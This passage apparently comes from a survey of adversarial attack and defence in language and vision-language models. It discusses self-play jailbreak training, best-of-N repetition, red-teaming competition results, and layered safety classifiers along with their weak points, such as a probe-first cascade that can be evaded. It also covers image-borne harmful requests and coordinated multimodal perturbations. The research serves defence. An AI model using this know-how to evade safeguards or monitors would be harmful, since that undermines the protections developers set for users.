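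If the attacker also earns other rewards, the zero-sum premise fails, and the attacker may have no reason to send $a_0$ even though it works. Liu and colleagues add such rewards for correct formatting and for keeping the intent of a seed prompt. They treat these rewards as limits on which policies the players may use and state that the theorem still holds. But the limits require the attacker to be able to write harmless prompts and the defender not to refuse them, which excludes the two policies the proof depends on, always sending $a_0$ and always refusing. One can repair the proof by changing only how the players handle harmful prompts, provided the defender can tell which prompts are harmful. The guarantee then covers only prompts that an attacker within these limits could write.

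The guarantee depends on convergence, which Liu and colleagues say they do not prove. For a model with fixed responses, an approximate equilibrium would be enough, because the contradiction would still arise if neither player could gain as much as 0.5 by moving alone. But confirming such an equilibrium would require checking the attacker's possible gain over all prompts, which is the same problem as the inner maximisation.

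If the reward model scores a harmful response as safe, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it and the defender gets none for avoiding it, so training does not correct the error. If the reward model scores some refusals as unsafe, always refusing no longer guarantees a score of 0, so the proof fails.

### What self-play achieved

In the experiment, a single language model played both attacker and defender. It rewrote harmful and harmless seed prompts as the attacker, then responded to the rewritten prompts as the defender, and a separate classifier judged the results. The harmless prompts stop the defender from winning by refusing everything. Liu and colleagues trained five models this way, each in about two to four hours on four graphics processors.

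Self-play training lowered the success rate of adversarial jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak against a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 74.2% to 37.2%. Training the defender alone on static attacks lowered it only to 50.5%. On another set of jailbreaks, the success rate was about 10% with either method. Self-play also produced more varied attacks, with no tactic appearing in more than 30% of prompts, while an attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its prompts.

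The defender is still far from safe on every prompt. During training, its responses to its own attacker became almost entirely harmless, but PAIR, a method that refines a prompt over repeated attempts, succeeded 10.8% of the time against the 14-billion-parameter model, down from 21.8% before training. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several conversation turns, succeeded in 66% of cases, down from 76%. The theorem covers only single prompts, so it does not apply to multi-turn attacks.

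Few versions of this kind of training exist for vision-language models. The proof does not require the prompt to be text, but the attacker would have to search over images as well. *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets an image-editing model against a vision-language model in alternating rounds. The editor might, for example, add a distracting object while leaving the objects in the question intact. The goal is accurate perception, not safety. The game is not zero-sum, because an acceptable edit that fails to mislead the defender still earns the attacker 0.2, while the defender gets up to 1 for the right answer.

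Bao and colleagues also train the defender only on edited images that it gets right in three to seven out of ten attempts. This makes learning easier, but it discards the most successful attacks, which matter most to a minimax defender. *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (2026) does address jailbreaks that combine images and text. Its attacker searches for new jailbreaks, and the defender learns by supervised fine-tuning on a growing archive of successful ones, mixed with harmless data.

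### Should the game be zero-sum?

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object to letting both players optimise the same surrogate loss. Training replaces classification error, the quantity that matters, with cross-entropy, which has useful gradients and is an upper bound on the error, up to a scale factor. The defender limits the error by lowering this bound, but the attacker may raise it without causing any errors.

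In a classifier with 1,000 classes, one perturbation might leave the right class with a probability of 0.11% and every other class with slightly less. The classifier is still correct, although its cross-entropy loss is $-\ln 0.0011 = 6.8$. Another perturbation might give the right class 49% and a wrong one 51%, which causes an error with a loss of only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would pick the first perturbation, even though only the second causes an error.

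Robey and colleagues therefore have the attacker maximise the margin, the score of the best wrong class minus the score of the right one, which is positive exactly when the classifier errs. The defender still minimises cross-entropy. On nine robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, the resulting attack came within 0.2 points of AutoAttack with far fewer steps. Using it in training prevented the familiar late decline in robustness. Between the best and last stages of training, robust accuracy under PGD fell from 46.7% to 39.9% with standard adversarial training, but only from 45.7% to 45.4% with the new method. The best stages were about equally robust, so the benefit was in stability. The attack needs a separate search for each wrong class, which would mean 999 searches per image for ImageNet.

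This objection leaves the minimax view mostly intact. Robey and colleagues accept that the game played on actual errors is zero-sum, and their two objectives approximate its solution better.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that safety training isn't zero-sum. If the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. They instead reward the attacker for getting a compliant answer to a harmful request or a deflection of a harmless one. Attacker and defender are separate models, and a judge compares pairs of responses instead of scoring them one at a time.

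Their defender did much better than Liu and colleagues' on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On adversarial prompts from HarmBench, a standard test set, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time, compared with 16.8% for self-play and 31.6% for the original model. Under PAIR, the rates were 7.2%, 37.2% and 45.0%. But the two methods differ in several ways. In the variant closest to self-play, which used separate models and the non-zero-sum reward but kept the individual scores, HarmBench attacks still succeeded 14.9% of the time, so most of the improvement on that test came from other changes. For instance, removing the moving average of the models' parameters raised the rate from 4.7% to 19.9%, which fits the idea that averaging damps cycles. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also trains attacker and defender together. It uses GRPO, the same reinforcement-learning method as the 14.9% variant,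 but with dense rewards on several channels and a staged curriculum.

The non-zero-sum game gives up the guarantee for every prompt. Paulus and colleagues show that their game has a unique equilibrium, thanks to a penalty $\beta$ for departing from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With that penalty, the best defender satisfies

$$\pi^*(d \mid a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(d \mid a)\, e^{R(a,d)/\beta}.$$

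At their setting of $\beta = 0.1$, a response whose reward is 1 lower than another's becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to it, but its probability never reaches zero. A proponent of minimax could add that gibberish is a scoring problem. If the payoff counts harm done and harmless requests left unanswered, gibberish in reply to a harmful request gains the attacker nothing, and the game can remain zero-sum.

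Attackers' costs are harder to fit into a minimax game. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) derives conditions for a unique mixed equilibrium in which the attacker sometimes doesn't attack. Hamm and Mehra argue that the minimax guarantee still holds against imperfect attackers in general, and the same argument can be made for this one.

A guarantee can hold and still be a poor guide to choosing a defence. Suppose a free attack succeeds 0.5 of the time against defence A and 0.2 of the time against defence B, while another attack succeeds 0.6 of the time against either but costs the attacker the equivalent of 0.3 of a success. If the defender ignores costs, the worst-case success rate is 0.6 for both defences, so the guarantee gives no reason to prefer either. An attacker who counts costs uses the free attack on A, for a net gain of 0.5, and the costly one on B, for a net gain of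 0.3. Attacks therefore succeed less often against A, at 0.5 compared with 0.6 for B. Pinot and colleagues subtract the attacker's cost from the shared payoff. This keeps the game zero-sum, but it would lead the defender here to choose B, because the defender's loss is then counted as 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B.

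## Why the defender usually has the worse position

A minimax defence caps the success rate of the best attack, but the cap isn't guaranteed to be low. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) predict that advanced AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term. They argue that an attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to guard against every threat. Sun and colleagues describe the same asymmetry for multimodal models.

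The claim that the defender is usually worse off tends to combine four arguments, about who moves first, how many kinds of attack exist, how often an attacker can try, and how much harm false alarms do. Each argument has its own premises, and a defender can sometimes remove one disadvantage without removing the others.

### The attacker can study the defence first

A company has to deploy a defence before anyone attacks it. If the defence then stays the same and the attacker can probe it, the attacker has the advantage of moving second. In the two-filter game, a coin toss holds the attacker to 0.5 as long as the result stays secret. Suppose the attacker can find out which filter is running. A defender who filters images with probability $p$ then faces an expected success rate of

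$$0.8p + 0.9(1-p) = 0.9 - 0.1p,$$

which is lowest at $p = 1$. The defender can do no better than to filter images every time, so the value of the game rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

The best objection is that the defender can move again after an attack. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block an attack after noticing it, and the attacker then has to find another. If finding an attack takes $t$ hours on average, and noticing and blocking it takes $T$ hours, the attacker has a working attack for a fraction $T/(t+T)$ of the time.

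The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests the safeguards of leading models. In one comparison in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its experts needed 10 minutes to break one system and over 7 hours to break another. If the developer took a day to respond, attackers as quick as these experts would have a working attack 99% of the time against the weaker system and 77% of the time against the stronger one. If the developer took an hour, the figures would be 86% and about 13%. A fast response therefore helps much more when attacks are hard to find.

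The objection does not apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. UK AISI notes that the developer cannot patch copies on other people's computers, and that users can switch off any separate monitoring model. Ordinary software has a similar problem. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospitals to install security fixes, and attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw in systems that have not installed it.

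Defenders can sometimes get new tools before attackers do, which Guo and colleagues list among the forces that could eventually favour defence. Anthropic tried this in 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large US technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese and Russian ones that had no access. Relative to the others, the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. They also fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, so early access evidently led to more repairs. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not change.

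### One success is enough

An attacker who knows many ways to attack a model needs only one of them to work. The defender has to stop them all, and a single failure may do as much harm as several. If a defence stops each of 20 unrelated kinds of attack with probability 0.95, it stops all 20 with probability only $0.95^{20} = 0.36$. The attacker doesn't have to see the defence for this to matter, because they can simply try all 20. (Each modality that a model accepts tends to lengthen the list.)

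Guo and colleagues suggest that AI could make the problem worse, because automated searches for flaws are partly random and the two sides may find different ones. Suppose the defender has found and repaired 80% of the flaws in a system, and the attacker finds ten of the original flaws through an independent search. The chance that at least one of the ten is unrepaired is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%.

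Layered defences are the strongest reply, because the same attack then has to succeed several times. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. But real filters tend to miss the same attacks. For two filters that each miss a share $m$, with a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, the share that gets past both is

$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m).$$

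With $m = 0.1$, this is 1% when $\rho = 0$, 5.5% when $\rho = 0.5$, and 10% when $\rho = 1$, in which case the extra filter adds nothing.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic examined how far such errors overlap. Their classifiers check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One kind is a separate language model that reads the conversation. Another, called a probe, computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model that is answering the user, which takes almost no extra compute. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests, the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a separate classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers. The team tuned the weights of each combination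 on the same static data, which could make the results look better than they are, but equal weights did almost as well for the best pair.

Some arrangements of layers don't make the attacker's task harder. In Anthropic's production system, the probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, and blocking depends on the two scores combined. An attacker can therefore escape by fooling the probe alone. If the probe missed 2% of attacks and the second stage missed 5% of the attacks passed to it, the system would miss $1 - 0.98 \times 0.95 = 6.9\%$, more than either stage alone. The arrangement saves computing power and reduces false alarms, but it is safe only if the probe flags exchanges even on weak suspicion.

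Attacks that get past the filters can also make the model's answers less useful. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions while applying two attacks that disguise requests and answers. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. This loss of accuracy is a drawback for the attacker, but the difference between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise could reduce it, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Sun and colleagues prefer to limit what a system is allowed to do, which they argue works however strong the attack is.

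*Cybersecurity AI* (2025), which tried to test the asymmetry directly, reports near-parity between AI attackers and AI defenders in live hacking contests that also scored teams on keeping their own services running. This is evidence against a universal advantage for attackers, but the contests left out some of what slows real defenders down, such as repairs that conflict with other software.

### Failed attempts can be repeated

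A model's answers are partly random, and small changes to an input can change the answer, so an attacker who fails can try again. This is an advantage even to someone who knows only one kind of attack. If attempts succeed independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Even if a defence blocks 99% of attempts ($p = 0.01$), an attacker whose attempts succeed independently has a 50% chance of getting through at least once in 69 attempts, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300.

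Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured the effect of repetition on models that are now old. They sent each of 159 harmful requests up to 10,000 times with small random changes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when each was sent once, unchanged. With 100 altered versions of each, 41% of the requests succeeded at least once, and with 10,000 versions 78% did. With image or audio inputs and 7,200 attempts per request, success rates ranged from 25% to 88% on six vision-language models and from 59% to 87% on four models that accept audio.

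These figures support the argument from repetition, but also the main objection to it, that attempts are not independent. After 10,000 attempts, 22% of the requests had still not succeeded. If every request had the same chance on every attempt, the 41% success rate after 100 attempts would imply about 0.5% per attempt, and practically all the requests would have succeeded by the 10,000th.

A mixture of easy and hard requests would produce this pattern. Suppose half the requests succeed with probability 2% per attempt and half with probability 0.01%. After 100 attempts, 87% of the easy requests and 1% of the hard ones have succeeded, or 44% overall. After 10,000 attempts, all the easy requests and 63% of the hard ones have, or 82% overall. If every request had the average probability of about 1%, the share would already be 64% after 100 attempts. Unequal probabilities can never raise this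 share, because $(1-p)^n$ is a convex function of $p$ and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^n\big] \;\ge\; \big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^n.$$

The left side is the expected share of requests that never succeed.

Attempts on the same request are also not independent, so the attacker has to vary them to gain much from repetition. With 500 attempts on text, random changes gave success rates 3.5 to 22 times as high as exact repetition on the three models compared.

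Hughes and colleagues fitted their results with the power law $-\log(\text{success rate}) = aN^{-b}$, where $N$ is the number of attempts. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, they predicted the final success rates with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that the success rate does not follow a clean power law, and that averaging over unequal requests can produce something similar. The forecasts were fairly accurate over a tenfold increase in attempts, but this disagreement is a reason not to extend them much further.

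The defender can also interrupt the attempts by blocking accounts. Suppose each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability $r$. An attempt then ends in success with probability $p$, in a ban with probability $(1-p)r$, and otherwise in another attempt, so the attacker succeeds before being banned with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)r}.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $r = 0.05$, an attacker who never gives up succeeds 17% of the time, but one with ten accounts succeeds 84% of the time. Banning is therefore only as effective as the obstacles to opening a new account, and it can't stop someone who runs an open-weight model at home, because they don't need an account.

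### False alarms outnumber attacks

The defender has to screen every input, and nearly all of them are harmless. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that catches every attack but wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs raises about 100 false alarms for each attack caught. More generally, if a share $\pi$ of inputs are attacks, and the detector flags a share $h$ of attacks and a share $f$ of harmless inputs, the number of false alarms per attack caught is

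$$\frac{f(1-\pi)}{h\pi}.$$

Sun and colleagues measured false positive rates of 1% for DataSentinel, 33% for a method that counts the tasks in a prompt and 69% for a filter based on a language model. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, these rates would produce roughly 100, 3,300 and 6,900 false alarms per attack, even if the detectors missed no attacks.

The defender has this disadvantage because attacks are rare, and would have it even if attackers never adapted or tried twice. Guo and colleagues observe that a false alarm disrupts someone's legitimate work, whereas a failed attack usually has little consequence for the attacker.

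A flagged input can get a closer look instead of a refusal, though. The earlier version of Anthropic's system, introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), refused 0.38% of real traffic. In a month-long trial of the newer version on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic for a closer look, but the system marked only 0.05% for refusal. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, that is at most five wrongful refusals per attack, compared with 38 for the earlier version. If only one in a million were an attack, there could still be 500 wrongful refusals per attack with the newer version.

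Repeated attempts also make attackers easier to recognise. Suppose a detector flags 1% of harmless inputs and half of all attacks. A user who sends 100 harmless inputs will get one flag on average, and an attacker who makes 100 attempts will get 50. Reviewing every account with at least ten flags would catch practically all such attackers and fewer than one in a million of the harmless users. In practice, some harmless users trigger more false alarms than others, which this calculation ignores. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did, so a chemist doing legitimate work might collect ten flags in a week.

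### What more computing power buys each side

Attackers can use computing power for longer searches, and defenders can use it for larger models or more adversarial training. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compared the two using text models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the models were used as classifiers, for instance to recognise spam or judge film reviews.

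A model's size alone did not reliably protect it. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest, but on spam, a model more than 50 times larger than another was easier to attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures robustness by the computing power an attacker needs, likewise found that larger models were not consistently safer. UK AISI compared the capability of different models with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found almost no relation ($R^2 = 0.097$).

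More computing power for the attacker, by contrast, helped steadily. If $\rho$ is the success rate and $\kappa$ the computing power spent on the attack, Howe and colleagues fit the relation

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b.$$

Multiplying the computing power $\kappa$ by 100 multiplies the odds of success by $100^a$. If $a$ were 0.5, this would raise an attack's success rate from 1% to about 9%.

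On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training also cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean inputs usually held steady or improved.

To see which side gains when both spend more, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computing power an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after a given amount of adversarial training. On logarithmic axes the points lie close to a line with slope $s$, so

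$$C_{\text{attack}} \propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}.$$

The slope was below 1 for every model size. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who doubled their spending would force the attacker to spend only 1.41 times as much, so an attacker who also doubled their spending would gain an advantage.

The slope compares how fast attack and defense compute grow, not their totals, so it does not show that attacking takes less compute than defending. The attack figure also covers only one input, whereas the defender trains once. An attacker who has to run a new search for every input could end up using more compute than the defender, although one with a reusable attack would not.

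The balance also shifted towards the defender as the models grew. Howe and colleagues think that attacking could eventually take more compute than defending if this trend continues. Their prediction extrapolates far beyond the small classifiers they tested and assumes that the training covers the attack. Models trained on attack text at the end of an input were not reliably protected when the text came at the beginning, whatever their size.

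### Public red-teaming competitions

*The Attacker Moves Second* reports that adaptive attacks overcame most of twelve published defences. In red-teaming competitions, organisers invite people to attack a system to find its weaknesses. These competitions show how models hold up against many motivated attackers. CAISI, NIST's centre for testing AI, considers them a better guide to real adversaries than its other evaluation methods alone.

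The security company Gray Swan (2025) ran one such competition with UK AISI in March and April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Participants tried to make AI agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions, break specific rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) analyses the results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition limited to attacks using instructions hidden in material such as e-mails, documents and code.

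| | 2025 competition | Later competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successful attempts | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Success per attempt, all models | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Success per attempt, by model | 1.5–6.5% | 0.5–8.5% |

Every model failed at least some of the time in both competitions. The average rates were similar, but the tasks and models were different, so the averages do not show that defences failed to improve. The spread between models is more informative. Attacks succeeded on 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 139 attempts for an even chance of success against Claude Opus 4.5, but only eight against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

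Those calculations probably understate the defender's disadvantage once attackers share what they have found. When the organisers of the 2025 competition reused a selected set of attacks, the success rate approached 100% within ten queries on most models. An average over all attempts is lower because it includes thousands of poor ones that nobody would reuse. The selected attacks also worked on models outside the competition.

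Automation reduces the attacker's labour further. OpenAI tested an automated attacker called GPT-Red on a replica of a prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to find weaknesses in its own models, so automation can also help the defender if the defender uses it first.

### Defences that have become harder to beat

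Repeated tests of Anthropic's classifiers give some idea of how much a layered defence can improve. Participants tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most forbidden questions in a field. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as high-risk if, for more than five of eight test questions, it got an answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Per 1,000 attempts |
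|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads input and output together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Production system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The production system had one high-risk failure in about 1,700 hours of attacks, and nobody found an attack that made it answer all eight questions at half the normal detail. It gave better protection than the older pair of classifiers with only 3.5% of the computing power, which suggests that the attacker's advantage does not always grow.

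The last row, however, is based on only one event. At the older system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer systems together had 8 in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older rate, which is somewhat firmer evidence of progress. The prizes and questions also changed between tests. Experts outside the prize programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two classifiers in sequence, although this took considerable effort and automated tools.

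UK AISI's comparison of two systems released six months apart supports the same conclusion. Experts needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system and over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to break the later one. This is partly because they could use a publicly known weakness against the earlier system but had to invent a new attack for the later one. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

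The improvement is uneven. The 7-hour figure is for biological misuse, one of the harms developers guard against most heavily. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a UK AISI researcher, gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to break than closed ones. UK AISI found that resistance depended mainly on how much effort a developer had put into safeguards.

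UK AISI has also found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so none of those systems had a defence that never fails. UK AISI sets a more modest aim for safeguards, which is to delay when a dangerous capability becomes easily and widely available. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break will not stop a determined group, but it may deter people who would have spent only ten minutes.

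## How extra modalities change the balance

The defender's disadvantages described so far would exist even if models accepted only text. Images and sound give the attacker more ways to attack, although a second source of information can also help the defender detect an attack.

### Small changes to many numbers

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and ten seconds of speech sampled 16,000 times a second is a list of 160,000. An attacker can change every number by a tiny amount. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear classifier to show how such changes add up. It computes a score $w \cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i$ and picks a class by the sign of the score. If each number may change by at most $\epsilon$, the largest possible shift in the score is

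$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon} \sum_i w_i\delta_i = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

The attacker gives each pixel's change the same sign as that pixel's weight, as in a step of projected gradient descent (PGD), so that every change pushes the model's output in the same direction. The total shift is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by its weight. Extra pixels add terms to this sum without lowering the limit on how much each pixel can change, so the attacker can shift the output further.

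The smallest budget that brings the score to zero is therefore $|w \cdot x| / \sum_i |w_i|$. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses twice this amount, which exactly reverses the score. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and the score is 5. With 150,528 inputs, a change of 0.0033 per input is enough, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Random noise of that size would typically shift the score by only about 0.013, because its effects mostly cancel. With 1,000 inputs, each would have to change by 0.5, half the range.

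Text can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps. A gradient predicts the effect of a slight change in a token's vector, but the attacker has to switch to a different token's vector, where the prediction may be wrong. The attacker has plenty of texts to choose from, since 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form $10^{100}$ sequences, but searching them is difficult. That difficulty no longer matters once somebody finds a text that works and shares it.

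In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) proved that, for a wide class of networks before training, the shift grows like $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, rather than in proportion to $d$ as Goodfellow and colleagues had expected. Networks with more inputs usually start training with smaller weights, of a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the sizes of $d$ weights add up to about $\sqrt{d}$. In their experiments, the dependence on $d$ persisted after training, including adversarial training, but weakened and eventually disappeared with stronger regularisation.

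In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of resolution on 192 networks. They used three image collections, each at four resolutions, and combined four architectures with adversarial training, one of two kinds of input cleaning, or no defence. For each image, they looked for the smallest perturbation that caused an error. The table shows the typical change per pixel that was enough to cause errors on 90% of images for the most robust network at each resolution. The figures are converted from mean squared error into brightness steps out of 255.

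| Task | 64 × 64 pixels | 400 × 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a vegetable seed | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| Identify a dish | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Identify the AI generator that made a picture | 2.2 | 0.5 |

The necessary change per pixel was 2.4 to 4.8 times smaller for the larger images. These images contain 39 times as many numbers, so the square-root rule predicts a factor of about 6. Forcing a particular wrong label took, on average, only 1.5 to 2 times as much change per pixel as causing any error. A defender could shrink images before passing them to the model, but the low-resolution networks were typically less accurate on clean images.

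Some theorems go further and conclude that adversarial examples are inevitable in high dimensions. One of them, by Shafahi and colleagues, assumes that each class of images spreads fairly evenly over the space of possible inputs. Let $U$ be the highest probability density of a class and $\gamma$ the permitted mean squared change. The chance that the classifier gets an image wrong, or that an attacker can make it do so, is then at least

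$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi d\gamma}}{2\pi\sqrt{d\gamma}}.$$

If $U$ stays bounded, this bound approaches 1 as $d$ grows. But Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes occupy a volume of roughly $e^{-\lambda d}$, with $\lambda$ between 0.66 and 2.97, which makes $U$ at least $e^{\lambda d}$. For the perturbations in their tests, $\pi\gamma$ was around 0.0003 or less, so the bound is far below zero and gives no information. However, their volume estimates rely on flipped, cropped and otherwise altered copies of a few hundred or thousand originals, which may make the classes look more compact than they are.

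The cause of the trend is still unsettled. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are less linear in the adversarial direction than in random ones, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear argument. Yet Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' estimates, which use only the gradient, closely matched the damage they measured, so the linear formula seems to be a useful approximation. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that fully connected networks with random weights almost always have adversarial examples when the input dimension is large. This suggests that the architecture is partly responsible, but the result may not hold once training changes the weights.

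### Harmful requests in pictures

Safety training relies heavily on written examples, and a model that refuses a written request may comply when a picture conveys the same intent. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested this with 472 harmful intents on ten vision-language models of 2 to 32 billion parameters. In one condition, the image showed either something harmful or the harmful request in writing, and the text neutrally asked for the steps of the activity in the image. In another, they paired the harmful picture with an unrelated, harmless question. The table gives refusal rates for six of the models and the average for all ten.

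| Model | Harmful text, no image | Harmful picture, neutral text | Harmful words in image, neutral text | Harmful picture, harmless question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 93.4% | 100% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 50.8% | 93.9% | 17.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 89.1% | 99.5% | 17.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 57.8% | 89.2% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 62.1% | 78.8% | 18.6% |
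| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 10.4% | 61.7% | 3.5% |
| Average of all ten | 92.6% | 65.3% | 87.5% | 18.0% |

Safety training evidently carries over fairly well to words in an image, but less well to what a picture shows. All ten models refused the written version more often than the pictured one. A model's refusal rate on text is also a poor guide to its behaviour with pictures. The refusal rates of the two versions of Qwen3.5-9B differ by about one percentage point on text and by 43 points on pictures.

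These figures probably overstate the gap. Li and colleagues selected intents that models tend to refuse in text, which raises the first column. A picture can also be more ambiguous than a sentence, so some answers counted as compliance may be harmless.

Making a model more sensitive to harmful content in images can also make it refuse harmless questions. With no image, the ten models refused 2.6% of the harmless questions on average. An unrelated harmful picture raised this to 18.0%, and unrelated harmful words in the image raised it to 29.2%.

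Some attacks on images break no safety rule. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (Zhao, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested models that review scientific papers, where the attacker wants a better score. The models scored each paper from 1 to 10 on eight criteria, and perturbing a paper's figures raised the total by up to 14.11 points, an average of almost 1.8 per criterion. A filter that reads only the paper's text would miss this attack, because the text is unchanged. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't address it either, because a favourable review is an acceptable kind of answer.

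### Separate and coordinated attacks

An attacker who can alter both an image and its text might compute each perturbation with the other input left clean, and then use the two together. This is a separate attack. In a coordinated attack, the attacker chooses both perturbations jointly:

$$\max_{\delta_v,\,\delta_t} L(x_v+\delta_v,\; x_t+\delta_t),$$

where $v$ stands for the visual input and $t$ for the text. With a perfect search, coordination can never do worse, because the separately computed pair is one of the available choices. It helps only if the inputs interact. If the loss were the sum of an image part and a text part, the separate attack would already be optimal.

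Perturbations to different modalities interact in a shared embedding space. Suppose an image and its caption have vectors that point in the same direction in a plane, and the attacker can rotate each by up to 20 degrees. Rotating one of them lowers their cosine similarity from 1 to 0.94. Rotating them in opposite directions lowers it to 0.77, but rotating both the same way leaves it at 1 because the two perturbations cancel. An attacker who computes the perturbations separately has no reason to prefer either direction, and will rotate both vectors the same way half the time.

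Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022) introduced Co-Attack, an early coordinated method, in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*. According to *VLATTACK* (2023), Co-Attack first substitutes words, then uses the result to set the direction of the image perturbation. *VLATTACK* also criticises Co-Attack for being tested on only three tasks.

More recent work applies the idea to models that write answers. In an example from *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026), LLaVA describes a clean picture as a plane flying between mountains. After a PGD attack on the image alone, it reports an airplane and a bird. After a combined attack on image and text, it describes a tiger eating meat. This is one selected example, so it does not show how much coordinating the two attacks usually adds.

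### When image and text perturbations conflict

An attacker can use VARMAT's vulnerability measure to divide a budget between modalities, but the directions of the perturbations also matter and can conflict. *Band Together* (Xian, Yang and Yu, 2026) studies this in recommender systems, which rank products for the users of an online shop. The attacker perturbs the embeddings of an unpopular product's picture and description to get the product into as many users' top 50 recommendations as possible.

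For each modality $m$, the attacker follows the total gradient $G^m = \sum_u g_u^m$, where $g_u^m$ is the gradient for user $u$. Xian and colleagues measure how much a user influences its direction by

$$\frac{g_u^m\cdot G^m}{\|G^m\|\,\sum_{k}\|g_k^m\|},$$

which is large when the user's gradient is long and points the same way as the total.

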